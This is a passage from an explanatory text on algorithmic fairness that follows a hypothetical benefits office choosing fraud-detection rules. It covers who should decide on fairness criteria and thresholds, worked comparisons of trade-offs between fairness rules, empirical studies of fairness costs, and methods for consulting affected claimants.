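For these reasons, a developer should normally deliver probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers. A yes-or-no answer already contains a threshold, and a developer who does not know β and γ cannot set it properly. The decision-maker has to settle which groups to compare, which criterion to apply, and how much profit or other benefit to give up to meet it. Scantamburlo and colleagues argue that developers often lack both the knowledge of the setting and the competence to answer these questions. Because the decision-maker still depends on what the developer provides, the framework includes a minimum exchange of information between the two.

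| Decision-maker's aim | What the decision-maker tells the developer | What the developer gives the decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| Its own benefit only | The target variable | The model, its performance, and a way to convert scores into probabilities |
| Its own benefit, subject to a fairness criterion | The target variable and the groups to compare | The model, its performance, a separate conversion for each group, and the distribution of probabilities in each group |

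The conversion, called a calibration function, is necessary because many models produce scores that are not probabilities. Each group may need its own function, since a raw score of 60 might mean a 30% chance of an overpayment in one group and 20% in another. The distribution shows how many people in each group have each probability. Suppose the benefits office wanted to investigate 5% of group A and 5% of group B. If 5% of group A had a probability above 40%, and 5% of group B had one above 25%, the cutoffs would be 40% for group A and 25% for group B. Without the distributions, the office could not find these cutoffs or work out how many overpayments it would miss.

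Someone has to name the groups before a developer can produce figures for them. Some teams build fairness into the training data or the training process instead of adjusting the cutoffs later. The decision-maker then has to choose the fairness criterion, and often the decision rule, before training begins, and has less freedom to change the rule afterwards.

The exchange covers the target, groups, criterion and threshold from the inventory, but it doesn't require anyone to report where the labels came from. In the example of the two districts, labels alone made one district look four times as risky as the other. The exchange also starts from a fixed target, whereas the developers at CarCorp changed theirs when they ran short of data. It would help if the developer reported who recorded the labels and who is missing from them, and sent any change of target back to the decision-maker for approval.

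A larger weakness is that the decision-maker in this framework pursues its own benefit and may add a fairness criterion but doesn't have to. Claimants supply data and live with the results, but have no role in that choice.

### When one company sells the model and another uses it

Scantamburlo and colleagues allow for the possibility that a bank gets its model from an outside software company. This strengthens their case in one respect, because a company with fifty customers cannot know what a wrong decision costs each of them, so it has even less reason to set the threshold itself.

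An organization that buys a model has less control than a bank with its own data scientists. The seller has usually chosen the target and the labels before the sale, so the buyer may only be able to accept those choices or decline the contract. The seller's calibration may also be wrong for the buyer's population. Suppose a company trains a model in a city where 10% of claims contain an overpayment, then sells it to an office where the rate is 4%. If the two populations are otherwise alike, a claim that the model scores at 30% has only about a 14% chance of containing an overpayment at the new office. If the office investigated claims with that score, it would expect about two needless investigations for every useful one but get about six.

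A tax official interviewed by Veale and colleagues had a similar worry. A large supplier was offering models trained in other countries to a less wealthy European country, which seemed unprepared to pay for staff who could understand or adapt them. This was one official's concern about another country, not a documented failure, but it suggests that the division of roles depends on the buyer employing somebody who can understand what the seller delivers.

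Before signing, the benefits office should therefore test the model on its own past cases and get the calibration and distributions for each group it wants to compare. The seller should disclose the target, the source of the labels and the population behind them. Privacy rules may complicate the group comparisons, since some of the teams in Madaio and colleagues' study had no approved way to collect the demographic data they needed. If the seller refuses to provide the figures, the office can't use its authority over the criterion and should look for another supplier or do without the model, whatever duties the law also places on sellers and users.

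### The case for and against each party

Developers can say which combinations of error rates are possible and where the data are too thin to support a conclusion. They also have grounds to refuse work they think will do harm, as the modeller in the justice ministry did with race. But a different modeller might have agreed with the academic, and the people in the ministry's data could not have voted either modeller out. Developers also tend to fill gaps in their knowledge with their own experience. Participants in Madaio and colleagues' workshops suggested doing this when they had no contact with the people their systems affected, and one acknowledged that the team might be looking for different harms from those customers were experiencing.

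Domain experts know things that aren't in the database. In one police project, intelligence officers could correct a map of predicted burglaries because they knew that the local government had just changed a building's locks. An adviser in the Dutch study asked whether a "true positive" was really a fraudster or somebody who could not fill in the forms. Caseworkers can often tell the difference, and they have to act on the flags. The argument against giving domain experts the final word is that a new system may threaten their habits or interests. A tax analyst told Veale and colleagues that people lost faith in a model if it left out their preferred risk indicators, regardless of its results. One police lead found it hard to discuss equity with officers who were focused on where they could catch someone. Caseworkers who already investigate one group too often may also consider a model accurate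 when it flags that group too often.

Affected people bear the system's errors, usually without having agreed to it, which gives them the strongest moral claim to a say. They know what an investigation does to a household waiting for its rent money, and they may know why honest people in their position make mistakes on the form. But their interests differ. Lowering the false positive rate in one group may mean more wrong flags or more missed overpayments in another, and each group can reasonably prefer the option that favours it. The people who come to meetings may also differ from those most at risk. If a few representatives had the final word, they could be deciding for thousands of claimants who never chose them.

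Regulators can require a reluctant office to change, and in a democracy their authority ultimately comes from voters, including claimants. They also see many organisations, so they may notice a harm that one office would mistake for an isolated error. But they are further from the details of each system, and a single criterion would not suit them all. The worse error in a fraud system may be the lesser one in a system that finds families who need help. Some participants in Madaio and colleagues' study saw the same difficulty within a single company. They wanted central guidance but admitted that the right answer varied from case to case.

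The decision-maker knows what the system is for, controls the budget and can switch the system off. It also has to defend the results, which is a good reason to give it the choice. But it may gain from errors that hurt other people. An office with a savings target benefits from strictness, while the claimants it wrongly investigates bear the distress. Its authority therefore needs limits and a reviewer it does not control.

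### Five ways to arrange the decision

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The developer decides | It is quick, and the developer understands the model | A policy choice passes as a technical one |
| The decision-maker decides on advice | One person has to answer for the choice | That person can ignore the advice |
| A joint panel decides | Several kinds of knowledge meet in one room | Members can hide behind the vote |
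| Affected people have a veto | Nobody can impose the worst options on them | The existing practice survives, however bad it is |
| The law sets the rule | The same limits apply to everyone, and the debate is public | The rule may not suit the case |

Leaving the decision to the developer works well enough for choices that fail the test for a value judgement, such as which database program to use, but it is wrong for any choice in the inventory. The manager who relied on the technical team for error rates had in effect let that team decide a question of policy, and calling it a grey area did not change who had decided it.

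The contractor who showed the police two versions of the knife-crime model followed the second arrangement. The police could see how much accuracy the sensitive variables added and had to choose openly. Advice can also shape how people use a system. The analytics lead at a regional police force asked the force's ethics committee what to do with a ranked list of vulnerable victims, and the committee recommended working down the list in order. The arrangement is weak when only the developer gives advice, because the decision-maker then learns a lot about accuracy and very little about what an investigation is like.

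A joint panel brings in more people, but its membership can determine the result before the first meeting. On a panel of two developers, two caseworkers, two managers and one claimant that decides by majority, the claimant's vote matters only when the other six split three to three. If the panel approves a harmful system, each member can say the others would have outvoted them, which is the problem of many hands again. A panel is better at working out options and recording disagreement than at making the final choice.

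A veto gives affected people real power, and it suits cases where the main danger is that an organisation will build something nobody should build. One interviewee in the Dutch study described some citizens who were asked about a municipality's model and said no. The interviewee complained that they were rejecting technology in general rather than answering a targeted question. But the citizens may have been answering the question of whether to use a model at all, which is a legitimate one.

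Vetoing a model leaves the existing process in place, and that process may be worse for another group. In the earlier comparison of baselines, the model was better than the caseworkers for honest claimants in group A and no different for those in group B. Group B's representatives would have had nothing to gain from the model and might have vetoed it for other reasons, leaving group A with the caseworkers' higher rate. If every group had a veto, the office might never adopt anything, since nearly every option treats some group less well than another option would. A limited veto avoids most of these problems. Claimants' representatives could force the office to reconsider a choice once and answer their objection in writing, after which the decision would stand.

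A project manager cannot trade away rules set by law to meet a deadline, which matters if most teams behave like the 16 practitioners who left fairness out of such trade-offs. But when base rates differ, most systems could not meet a legal requirement for both equal precision and equal error rates. Law works better when it rules out some options and requires others to be examined.

The most defensible arrangement for a public office combines several of these. The law sets the limits, and the office's decision-maker must hear the other parties before choosing within them. Claimants' representatives can demand reconsideration, and someone outside the project reviews the result.

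### Decision rights at the benefits office

The table below applies this to the inventory, with a final row for the whole system. It assumes that the office is a public body under an elected council, the director acts as the decision-maker, and an external auditor reports to the council rather than the director.

| Choice | Who proposes | Who must be heard | Who decides | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
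| Problem | Director | Caseworkers, claimants' representatives, developer | Elected council | External auditor |
| Target | Head of investigations | Caseworkers, claimants' representatives, developer | Director | External auditor |
| Labels | Developer | Caseworkers who recorded past outcomes, claimants' representatives | Director | External auditor |
| Groups | Claimants' representatives | Developer, caseworkers, lawyer | Director | Elected council |
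| Criterion | Developer, with at least two options | Claimants' representatives, caseworkers, lawyer | Director | Elected council |
| Threshold | Head of investigations | Developer, caseworkers, claimants' representatives | Director | External auditor, every year |
| Baseline | Developer | Caseworkers, claimants' representatives | External auditor | Elected council |
| Launch of the whole system | Developer | Everyone named above | Director | External auditor |

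The council chooses the problem because deciding between recovering money and helping people with their forms is a matter of public policy. The auditor chooses the baseline because the director and the developer both benefit from a comparison that makes the model look good. Claimants' representatives propose the groups because they are more likely to know about a combination that nobody thought to record. The developer must then say which of those groups are too small to give reliable rates, and the lawyer which data the office may hold.

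The decision in the row on labels belongs to a director, even though it may seem too technical for one, because it involves a value judgement that someone has to defend in public. Replacing the old records with a random sample, as in the example of the two districts, would mean investigating hundreds of households with nothing wrong, and the director has to decide whether the improvement in the model is worth that burden. The developer can explain how large the improvement would be. Caseworkers can say whether a lighter check would find the same overpayments, and claimants' representatives can say what would make the process bearable.

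To keep the table from becoming a formality, every cell in the "who decides" column names one person or body, and nobody reviews their own decision. If a choice turns out to be unworkable, as the target did at CarCorp, the developer must stop and go back to the director. The names, advice and reasons go into the trade-off record, which is the written statement of the options, their effects and the choice. In a smaller office, one employee could hold several of the proposing and advising roles, but the reviewer should still come from outside, perhaps an auditor shared with neighbouring offices.

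### One owner or many

Each choice in the table has one owner, and the other people named have narrower duties that they can clearly fulfil or neglect. Critics may object that so many names spread responsibility until nobody has any, which would be right if all those people jointly owned every choice. But a developer who leaves out the error rates for a group has failed in a duty to inform, even if the director would have chosen the same criterion anyway. If the director receives the rates and ignores them, the director cannot blame the developer.

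When different people are responsible for different choices, each may review their own carefully and still miss harm caused by a combination. In the example of the woman with a score of 34%, the target and the labels each looked tolerable but together caused harm. This is why the table has a row on launch. Before the system goes live, the director has to review the complete results and accept or reject them as a whole, so that someone is always answerable for harm that no single choice explains.

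The opposite objection is that consultation may have no effect when a single person owns the decision. The director can invite claimants to comment and then do what she had already planned. This risk is serious, and naming an owner does increase it, but the arrangements in the table reduce it. Claimants' representatives propose the groups themselves, rather than only commenting on a finished proposal. They can force one reconsideration of any choice, and the director must then answer their objection in writing. The people who review her decisions do not work for her. How and when the office asks for advice also matters, because advice is hard to follow once the developer has finished the model.

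None of this stops a determined director from overruling everyone. Giving the decision to a panel would, but then nobody would clearly answer for the result, and a full veto could leave a bad practice in place. It is better to make the overruling visible. Once a year, the auditor can go through the trade-off record and count how often advice from claimants or caseworkers changed a choice. If it never did, the council should ask the director why she consults them, and consider taking some of the decisions itself.

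## Working out what each option costs, and to whom

The director of the benefits office has to choose a criterion and a threshold, but "fair to claimants" and "careful with public money" are too vague to choose between. Someone has to turn the disagreement into a short list of rules the office could follow, with the results of each. The developer does most of this work, which means fixing the number of people the office can investigate, calculating each group's results under different rules, discarding any rule that is worse than another on every count, and reporting how uncertain the figures are.

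Teams often don't compare the options. Harrison, Hanson and Ur, in *Towards Supporting and Documenting Algorithmic Fairness in the Data Science Workflow*, point out that the public does not know which alternatives to COMPAS Northpointe considered, or why it rejected them. They imagine the company choosing between equal accuracy and a limit on false positives. The fairness tools they reviewed mostly described a single model, or one model before and after a correction, so a team using them would not have seen the two options side by side.

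### Four rules for one office

Suppose a smaller benefits office receives 2,000 claims a year, 1,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B, and can investigate 480 of them. The developer keeps this number the same for every rule, because otherwise a rule could find more overpayments just by selecting more claims. The model gives each claim one of three scores, and the scores are accurate in both groups.

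| Chance of an overpayment | Claims in group A | With an overpayment | Claims in group B | With an overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 400 | 320 | 80 | 64 |
| 50% | 300 | 150 | 110 | 55 |
| 10% | 300 | 30 | 810 | 81 |
| All claims | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 200 |

The base rates are 50% and 20%, so the office cannot meet every criterion at once.

**Investigating the highest scores first** covers exactly the 480 claims with a score of 80%, 400 in group A and 80 in group B. It finds 320 + 64 = 384 overpayments and puts 80 + 16 = 96 people through a needless investigation. Precision is 80% in both groups, but an honest person in group A is eight times as likely to be investigated as one in group B.

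The other three rules move investigations from group A to group B. The office still investigates the highest-scoring claims in each group first, so the next claims it reaches in group B have a 50% chance of an overpayment, and the claims after those have only a 10% chance.

**Equal true positive rates.** Let a be the number of investigations in group A, which leaves 480 − a for group B. The two rates match when

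0.8a/500 = (64 + 0.5 × (400 − a))/200

This gives a ≈ 322, so the office moves 78 investigations to group B. It finds about 258 + 103 = 361 overpayments and wrongly investigates 64 + 55 = 119 people.

**Equal false positive rates.** To reach this point the office has to investigate all of group B's 50% claims and some of its 10% claims. The rates match when

0.2a/500 = (16 + 55 + 0.9 × (290 − a))/800

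Here a ≈ 272, and the office finds about 338 overpayments and wrongly investigates 142 people.

Under **equal selection rates**, the office investigates 240 people in each group. In group A it finds 192 overpayments and wrongly investigates 48 people. In group B it investigates all the 80% and 50% claims and 50 of the 10% claims, finding 64 + 55 + 5 = 124 overpayments and wrongly investigating 116 people.

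| Rule | Overpayments found | People wrongly investigated | Of these, in group A | Of these, in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores first | 384 | 96 | 80 | 16 |
| Equal true positive rates | 361 | 119 | 64 | 55 |
| Equal false positive rates | 338 | 142 | 54 | 87 |
| Equal selection rates | 316 | 164 | 48 | 116 |

| Rule | True positive rate, A and B | False positive rate, A and B | Precision, A and B |
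|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores first | 64% and 32% | 16.0% and 2.0% | 80% and 80% |
| Equal true positive rates | 52% and 52% | 12.9% and 6.9% | 80% and 65% |
| Equal false positive rates | 44% and 60% | 10.9% and 10.9% | 80% and 58% |
| Equal selection rates | 38% and 62% | 9.6% and 14.5% | 80% and 52% |

Because of rounding, one pair of group figures adds up to one more or one less than its total. The office always investigates 480 people, so each overpayment it no longer finds also means one more needless investigation.

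### Which options to discard

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The options that no other option dominates make up the Pareto frontier. On the frontier, improving one objective necessarily makes the other worse, according to the formal definition in *First-See-Then-Design* (2026). A team can find the frontier by producing many candidates and filtering out the dominated ones, as *FairPOT* (2025) does. It can also set a limit on the gap between groups, look for the best result within that limit, and repeat this for other limits. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) traces a frontier of this kind, with the lowest achievable loss for each permitted gap.

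Varying the limit can reveal options that nobody had proposed. Under highest scores first, the gap in false positive rates is 14 percentage points. If the office moves 110 investigations to group B's claims with a 50% chance of overpayment, it closes about 11 of those points but misses 33 overpayments it would have found. Moving another 18 closes the last 3 points, but these go to claims with a 10% chance of overpayment, and the office misses another 12 or 13. If it stops after the first 110 moves, it finds 351 overpayments and wrongly investigates 129 people, with a gap of less than 3 points. No fairness criterion describes that option exactly, but a director might well prefer it to all four rules.

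The options the team discards depend on the measures it uses. If it looks only at overpayments found and the gap in false positive rates, it discards the equal selection rates rule, because the equal false positive rates rule finds more overpayments with no gap. If it looks at the gap in true positive rates instead, it discards the two rules below equal true positive rates in the table, because that rule dominates both. If it counts wrongful investigations in each group separately, it keeps all four rules. Choosing the measures is also a value judgement, so the developer should show the director which options were discarded and why.

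A gap alone can also mislead. If the office picked its 480 claims at random, it would investigate 24% of everyone, so selection rates, true positive rates and false positive rates would all be equal across the two groups. But it would find only 168 overpayments and wrongly investigate 120 people in group A and 192 in group B, which is worse for honest people in both groups than any of the four rules. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that a policymaker who values fairness may accept an algorithm that another one dominates on accuracy. Some people would defend that choice, but nobody should make it by accident, so the table needs the number of people harmed in each group as well as the gap.

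### What would justify each move

If a wrongful investigation is equally bad for everyone and only the totals matter, the best rule is to investigate the people with the highest scores first, since this finds the most overpayments and wrongly investigates the fewest people. Anyone who prefers another rule must think either that a wrongful investigation harms people in group A more or that equality between the groups matters in itself.

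The developer can calculate how much worse a wrongful investigation would have to be in group A than in group B to justify moving investigations from A to B. Moving one investigation from a group A claim with an 80% chance of being an overpayment to a group B claim with a 50% chance spares 0.2 wrongful investigations in group A on average, adds 0.5 in group B and finds 0.3 fewer overpayments. If the office values finding one overpayment as much as sparing one person in group B a wrongful investigation, the move is justified only if a wrongful investigation in group A is at least (0.5 + 0.3)/0.2 = 4 times as bad as one in group B. If the office gave no weight to finding overpayments, the ratio would still be 2.5.

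| Move | Fewer wrongly investigated in A | More wrongly investigated in B | Fewer overpayments found | Ratio of harms needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From highest scores first to equal true positive rates | 16 | 39 | 23 | 4.0 |
| From equal true positive to equal false positive rates | 10 | 32 | 22 | 5.4 |
| From equal false positive to equal selection rates | 6 | 29 | 22 | 8.0 |

A ratio of 4 could be reasonable. If the office stops paying rent during an investigation, and most households in group A have no savings while most in group B do, the same delay could lead to eviction for a family in group A but only inconvenience one in group B. Data on savings and evictions would help the director, but she would still have to decide how much worse an eviction is than an inconvenience.

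She could also reject this reasoning because she believes honest people are owed the same chance of being left alone, whatever that does to the totals. The ratio would then be irrelevant, and the useful number would be how many overpayments are given up each year to equalize false positive rates, which is 46.

### How certain the figures are

All these figures are averages. By chance alone, investigating the highest scores first would find between about 367 and 401 overpayments in 95% of years. The range for equal true positive rates overlaps with that, but the two rules can still be told apart because they share 402 investigations and differ only in the 78 that move. The difference averages 23 overpayments and would usually lie between about 12 and 35. The developer should report a range for this difference, since the director is deciding between the two rules.

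The scores are estimates too. If the 50% figure for group B came from only 100 past claims, the true rate could easily be between 40% and 60%. The 78 moves would then add between 16 and 31 overpayments. Such uncertainty can change a conclusion. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) compared how much a mortgage variable improved a credit scorecard's predictions with how much it reduced fairness. After an adjustment for 99% confidence, the results no longer supported the claim that the gain outweighed the loss.

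Even with a large sample, an office learns the truth only about claims it investigates, and a bank only about loans it grants. The figures are therefore least reliable for people who would be investigated or given loans only under a new rule. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) describes research moving from frontiers that assume complete knowledge of the population to methods that estimate them from limited data, including data where outcomes are observed only for selected cases. A benefits office without a statistician could get much of the same protection by investigating a small random sample of low-scoring claims.

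### How much fairness costs in practice

The constructed office loses 6% of its detected overpayments by equalising true positive rates and 18% by equalising selection rates. Real systems have sometimes lost almost nothing. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) studied four programmes with a fixed number of places: mental health outreach to people at risk of returning to jail in Kansas, housing inspections in San Jose, support for students likely to drop out in El Salvador, and a simulated programme, built on public data, to help school crowdfunding appeals in the United States.

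Before any correction, the models heavily favoured some groups. In the Kansas programme, the true positive rate was 50% higher for white people than for others. The researchers set a separate threshold for each group to equalise true positive rates, kept the number of places the same, and tested the thresholds on later data. The gaps shrank substantially, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four settings.

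Rodolfa and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for why the loss was so small. When places are scarce, the cutoff falls in a part of the list where many people just above and below it have the outcome, so swapping one for another loses little. The constructed office differs because its scores drop from 80% straight to 50%. If the next claims in group B had a 78% chance of an overpayment, 78 moves would lose fewer than two overpayments instead of 23.

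Based on the same explanation, Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger trade-offs when a programme has many places, because the cutoff then lies further down the list, and when the data predict the outcome much less well for one group. They tested only one criterion, equal true positive rates, in programmes meant to help people. Their results are good evidence against assuming that fairness requires a large trade-off, but they don't show how large the trade-off would be for a fraud team that equalised false positive rates.

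More recent evidence from lending is consistent with this. In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) used 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, 15.2% of which ended in default within a year. Alcarva measured fairness by the disparate-impact ratio, which is the disadvantaged group's selection rate divided by the other group's, and accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random person who repays.

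| Model | AUC | Disparate-impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, a simple standard model | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| Neural network with a fairness correction during training | 0.765 | 0.84 |

A different correction, which gives some past applications more weight in training, raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 1.1 points. The neural network's correction lowered AUC by 2.7 points, but the corrected network still beats the plain logistic regression on both measures, so the logistic regression isn't on the frontier. A lender that compared only versions of its existing model would have missed this. The lender would also need to translate AUC into loans and defaults, because AUC averages over every possible threshold and the lender uses only one.

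Equal selection rates can require many errors even when the model is perfect. If the office in the constructed example had a perfect model and could investigate 700 claims, it would find all 700 overpayments and investigate nobody else. True positive rates and false positive rates would then both be equal across the groups without any added errors. But equal selection rates would require 350 investigations in each group. Group B has only 200 overpayments, so the office would wrongly investigate 150 people there and miss 150 overpayments in group A. When base rates differ, a better model reduces the extra errors needed to equalize error rates, but it can't eliminate those needed to equalize selection rates.

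### Equally accurate models

All four rules use the same set of scores. Another model could have the same overall accuracy but make mistakes about different people, which researchers call model multiplicity. Suppose the developer adds data on changes in working hours and trains a second model. With 480 investigations, it also finds 384 overpayments and wrongly flags 96 people.

| | Overpayments found in A | Overpayments found in B | Wrongly investigated in A | Wrongly investigated in B |
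|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 320 | 64 | 80 | 16 |
| Second model | 300 | 84 | 70 | 26 |

The second model narrows both gaps at no loss to the office, but ten more honest claimants in group B now face an investigation. When a team says that an improvement in fairness had no downside, it usually means that the organisation lost nothing.

Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, estimated how much disparity a team could remove this way. They started with the most accurate yes-or-no predictions they could make, then reversed some of them. Reversing the prediction for a person whose probability of having the outcome is p lowers expected accuracy by |2p − 1|/N, where N is the number of people. The loss is zero for someone at 50% and large for someone at 95%. In a dataset of 1,000 people, reversing the predictions for 50 people at 55% lowers expected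 accuracy by half a percentage point.

Dai and colleagues found that equalising selection rates reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point on two standard datasets, one on German credit and one on health, and by slightly more than two points on a third, on adults' incomes. Models drawn at random from the equally accurate ones were far less fair than the fairest one, so a team that chooses on accuracy alone is unlikely to pick the fairest. These are probably best-case figures, because ordinary training might never produce some of the models they counted, and their search used group membership directly, which may be unlawful in some settings.

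### The duty to search

In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) build a legal argument on these findings. American law on disparate impact can prohibit a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group, even unintentionally, unless the practice is necessary for a legitimate purpose. A model is hardly necessary if its developer could, with reasonable effort, have found an equally accurate one that did less harm. The person who sues usually lacks the data to find that alternative, but the developer has it and tries out many models anyway. Black and colleagues conclude that the organisation should have the duty to search and should document why it stopped looking.

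The lender Upstart agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model, and the monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white applicants. By trying different combinations of inputs and settings, the monitor found several alternative models with smaller gaps and performance within the original's margin of error. Upstart refused to adopt the monitor's approach, saying it "would unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models". The parties had never agreed on how large a difference in accuracy had to be to matter. An office could avoid that dispute by setting the threshold before it sees the results.

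A search can also find alternatives that only look better. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) give an extreme example in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* A rule that approves exactly those past applicants who repaid, and everyone who applies from now on, has perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the new data, but no bank could use it. A team therefore has to test alternatives on data that wasn't used to build them. Laufer and colleagues also prove that finding the best alternative is computationally intractable in general, but they think this rarely matters in practice. In their tests, generating many models at random sometimes reduced disparity without worsening performance. An organisation can therefore commit to a reasonable search without guaranteeing that it will find the fairest model.

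The legal basis for the duty to search has weakened in American lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a rule issued in April 2026 and in effect since July, states that federal credit law does not recognise disparate-impact liability. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) warns that courts may not agree. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains that liability remains under housing law, which covers many mortgages, and under some state laws. The moral case for searching doesn't depend on any of these statutes. If an office could have spared the worse-off group without doing its work any less well, it can't justify to the people it investigated why it never looked for a way to do so.

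### When a trade-off between metrics is not a conflict of values

In *Disciplining Deliberation*, Fazelpour (2024) objects to reading tables like these as a list of sacrifices. Requiring a model to meet a fairness criterion narrows the set of models a team can choose from, so mathematically the best remaining model can't be more accurate than the best overall. But accuracy here means agreement with recorded outcomes in a test, while people care about making good decisions over time. A model that is less accurate on the test can lead to decisions that are just as good or even better.

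One reason is that the records may be wrong, and more wrong for one group than another, as they were for the health-care algorithm that used cost as a measure of need. Suppose a quarter of the overpayments recorded among group A's 80% claims were the office's own miscalculations. The true rate would then be 60%, and moving an investigation from one of these claims to a 50% claim in group B would lose 0.1 overpayments on average instead of 0.3. The same 78 moves would lose 8 overpayments rather than 23, so most of the apparent trade-off would have come from bad records.

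Fazelpour's next reason is that a model often advises people who make the final decision. A slightly less accurate model may lead to better decisions if caseworkers understand it well enough to see when it is wrong, or if it does well on the cases they find hard. Effects over time also matter, and they can help or harm. A bank that equalises approvals by lending to people who cannot repay may damage their credit records and widen the gap it meant to close.

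The developer's table should therefore also report how often appeals or repeat checks overturned the recorded outcomes in each group, what happened after caseworkers acted on the flags, and how the results changed after a year. Before launch, the last two may have to come from a small trial. If there has been no trial, the table should state that its figures describe the model's flags, not the office's decisions.

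Fazelpour doesn't claim that conflicts disappear, and in the constructed office they wouldn't, because even with perfect records it would still have 480 investigations to divide between two groups. Fazelpour also points out that vagueness can be useful, because people who disagree about what makes a good applicant can sometimes work together as long as nobody forces them to define it. A table with numbers removes that vagueness. That loss seems acceptable in a system that decides about thousands of people, since the model will apply some exact definition whether or not anyone has agreed to it.

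### Options that are not on the frontier

Green's complaint that analysts look only at the moment of decision also applies to such tables. In pretrial detention, the usual table compares ways of choosing whom to jail. It omits the option of jailing fewer people, although several American jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending. Even with a perfectly accurate model, courts would detain Black defendants at a higher rate, because past and present discrimination has left them with a higher measured risk.

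Green proposes that a team ask two questions before comparing models: whether the differences between groups reflect an unjust social hierarchy, and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If the answer to both is no, he accepts the ordinary comparison of criteria. Otherwise, he thinks the team should start with reforms outside the decision and only then consider whether an algorithm would help.

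For the benefits office, this means adding rows to the table for options that have nothing to do with the model. One could be a gentler investigation that starts with a phone call, with the office still paying the claimant's rent during it. If that halved the harm of a wrongful investigation, equal selection rates, the rule that looks worst in the table, would do as much harm to honest claimants as 82 of the present investigations. That is less than the 96 under highest scores first, which is currently the best rule for them.

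Another row could cover a form that fills in wages automatically, so that fewer people make mistakes. To bring group A's base rate down to group B's, the form would have to prevent 300 of group A's 500 overpayments, which is a lot to expect. But preventing 68 overpayments that the office would otherwise have missed would make up for the difference between selecting the highest scores first and using equal selection rates.

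The developer can't estimate these effects from claims data alone and has no authority to redesign the form or keep paying the rent. Caseworkers could help with the estimates, and the director would have to find the money. The elected council should also see these rows while it is still deciding what problem the office is trying to solve, because once it has asked for a model that picks 480 people to investigate, the alternatives in the rows are no longer under consideration.

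## Asking domain experts and affected people, and settling disagreement

The director of the benefits office now has a table of options, and she must hear from caseworkers and claimants' representatives before she chooses one. Most of them have never heard of a false positive rate. In experiments, people like them have chosen among fairness criteria, given sensible reasons and even written their own criteria. But they seldom agree, and some change their minds partway through. The office therefore has to decide whom to invite, what to explain, what to ask and how to combine conflicting answers into one rule.

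### Whether other people can speak for claimants

Surveying the public, or asking staff to imagine what claimants want, would be cheaper than asking claimants themselves. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) tested how well people can judge what others want, in three surveys with 3,249 participants. In the first two, participants compared a public servant with an AI system that decided claims faster but wrongly rejected more of them. They marked their preference on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). About half answered for themselves, and the rest answered as they thought the other group (claimants or non-claimants) would.

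| | US survey | UK survey |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987 | 1,462 |
| Share who were claimants | 20% | 48% |
| Extra wrongful rejections people accepted for a decision one week sooner | 2.4 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| How much less claimants favoured the AI | 5.9 points | 5.7 points |
| How far non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness | 6.4 points | 4.2 points |
| How far claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness | 4.8 points | 0.9 points, which could be chance |

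In the UK survey, non-claimants guessed too high even though participants earned a bonus for guessing the other group's answers correctly. The researchers found no credible evidence that having claimed other benefits, knowing a claimant or expecting to claim soon improved people's guesses. In the third survey, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI systems. Claimants cared about wrongful rejections almost as much as other people did, but gave speed only about half as much weight.

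These gaps are modest on a 100-point scale, and the surveys covered speed and errors rather than fairness criteria. The gaps are still a reason not to rely on the public's average. If a fifth of the population are claimants and the gap is 5.9 points, the overall average is 1.2 points from the non-claimants' average and 4.7 points from the claimants', so the office would mostly be measuring the opinions of people it will never investigate. It should invite current claimants, including some it has wrongly investigated, and report their answers separately.

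Caseworkers need their own session, partly because professionals also disagree about fairness. *EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025) cites research on lending in which data scientists preferred criteria that compare groups, while loan officers cared mainly about how the system treated individuals. *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2022) recommends fitting the explanation to what each group knows and needs. A caseworker might want to go through individual files, while a claimant might first want to know what happens after a flag. Separate sessions also let claimants speak when the officials who decide on their rent money are not in the room.

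### Explain, ask, review, negotiate

Luo and colleagues designed EARN, a procedure named for its four steps, for people with no training in AI. They tried it with 18 volunteers who played loan applicants. The model was trained on the records of 1,000 German borrowers and rated people as good or bad credit risks, so a good rating benefited the applicant.

Each participant spent an hour with a researcher and an interactive tool. The tool showed every applicant as a small picture and sorted the pictures by group, actual credit and predicted credit, so that participants could see which applicants each criterion counted. They could also change a prediction and see how the results changed.

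The tool offered eight fairness criteria, five of which appear in earlier sections under plainer names. Participants named their three favourites, said how large a gap they would tolerate, and gave their reasons.

| Criterion | What it requires | People who ranked it first |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional statistical parity | Equal selection rates among people who are alike in a relevant respect, such as employment | 7 |
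| Counterfactual fairness | The same result for a person if only their age, sex or foreign-worker status were different | 6 |
| Consistency | Similar results for people with similar records | 5 |
| Equal opportunity | Equal true positive rates | 1 |
| Equalised odds | Equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates | 1 |
| Demographic parity | Equal selection rates | 0 |
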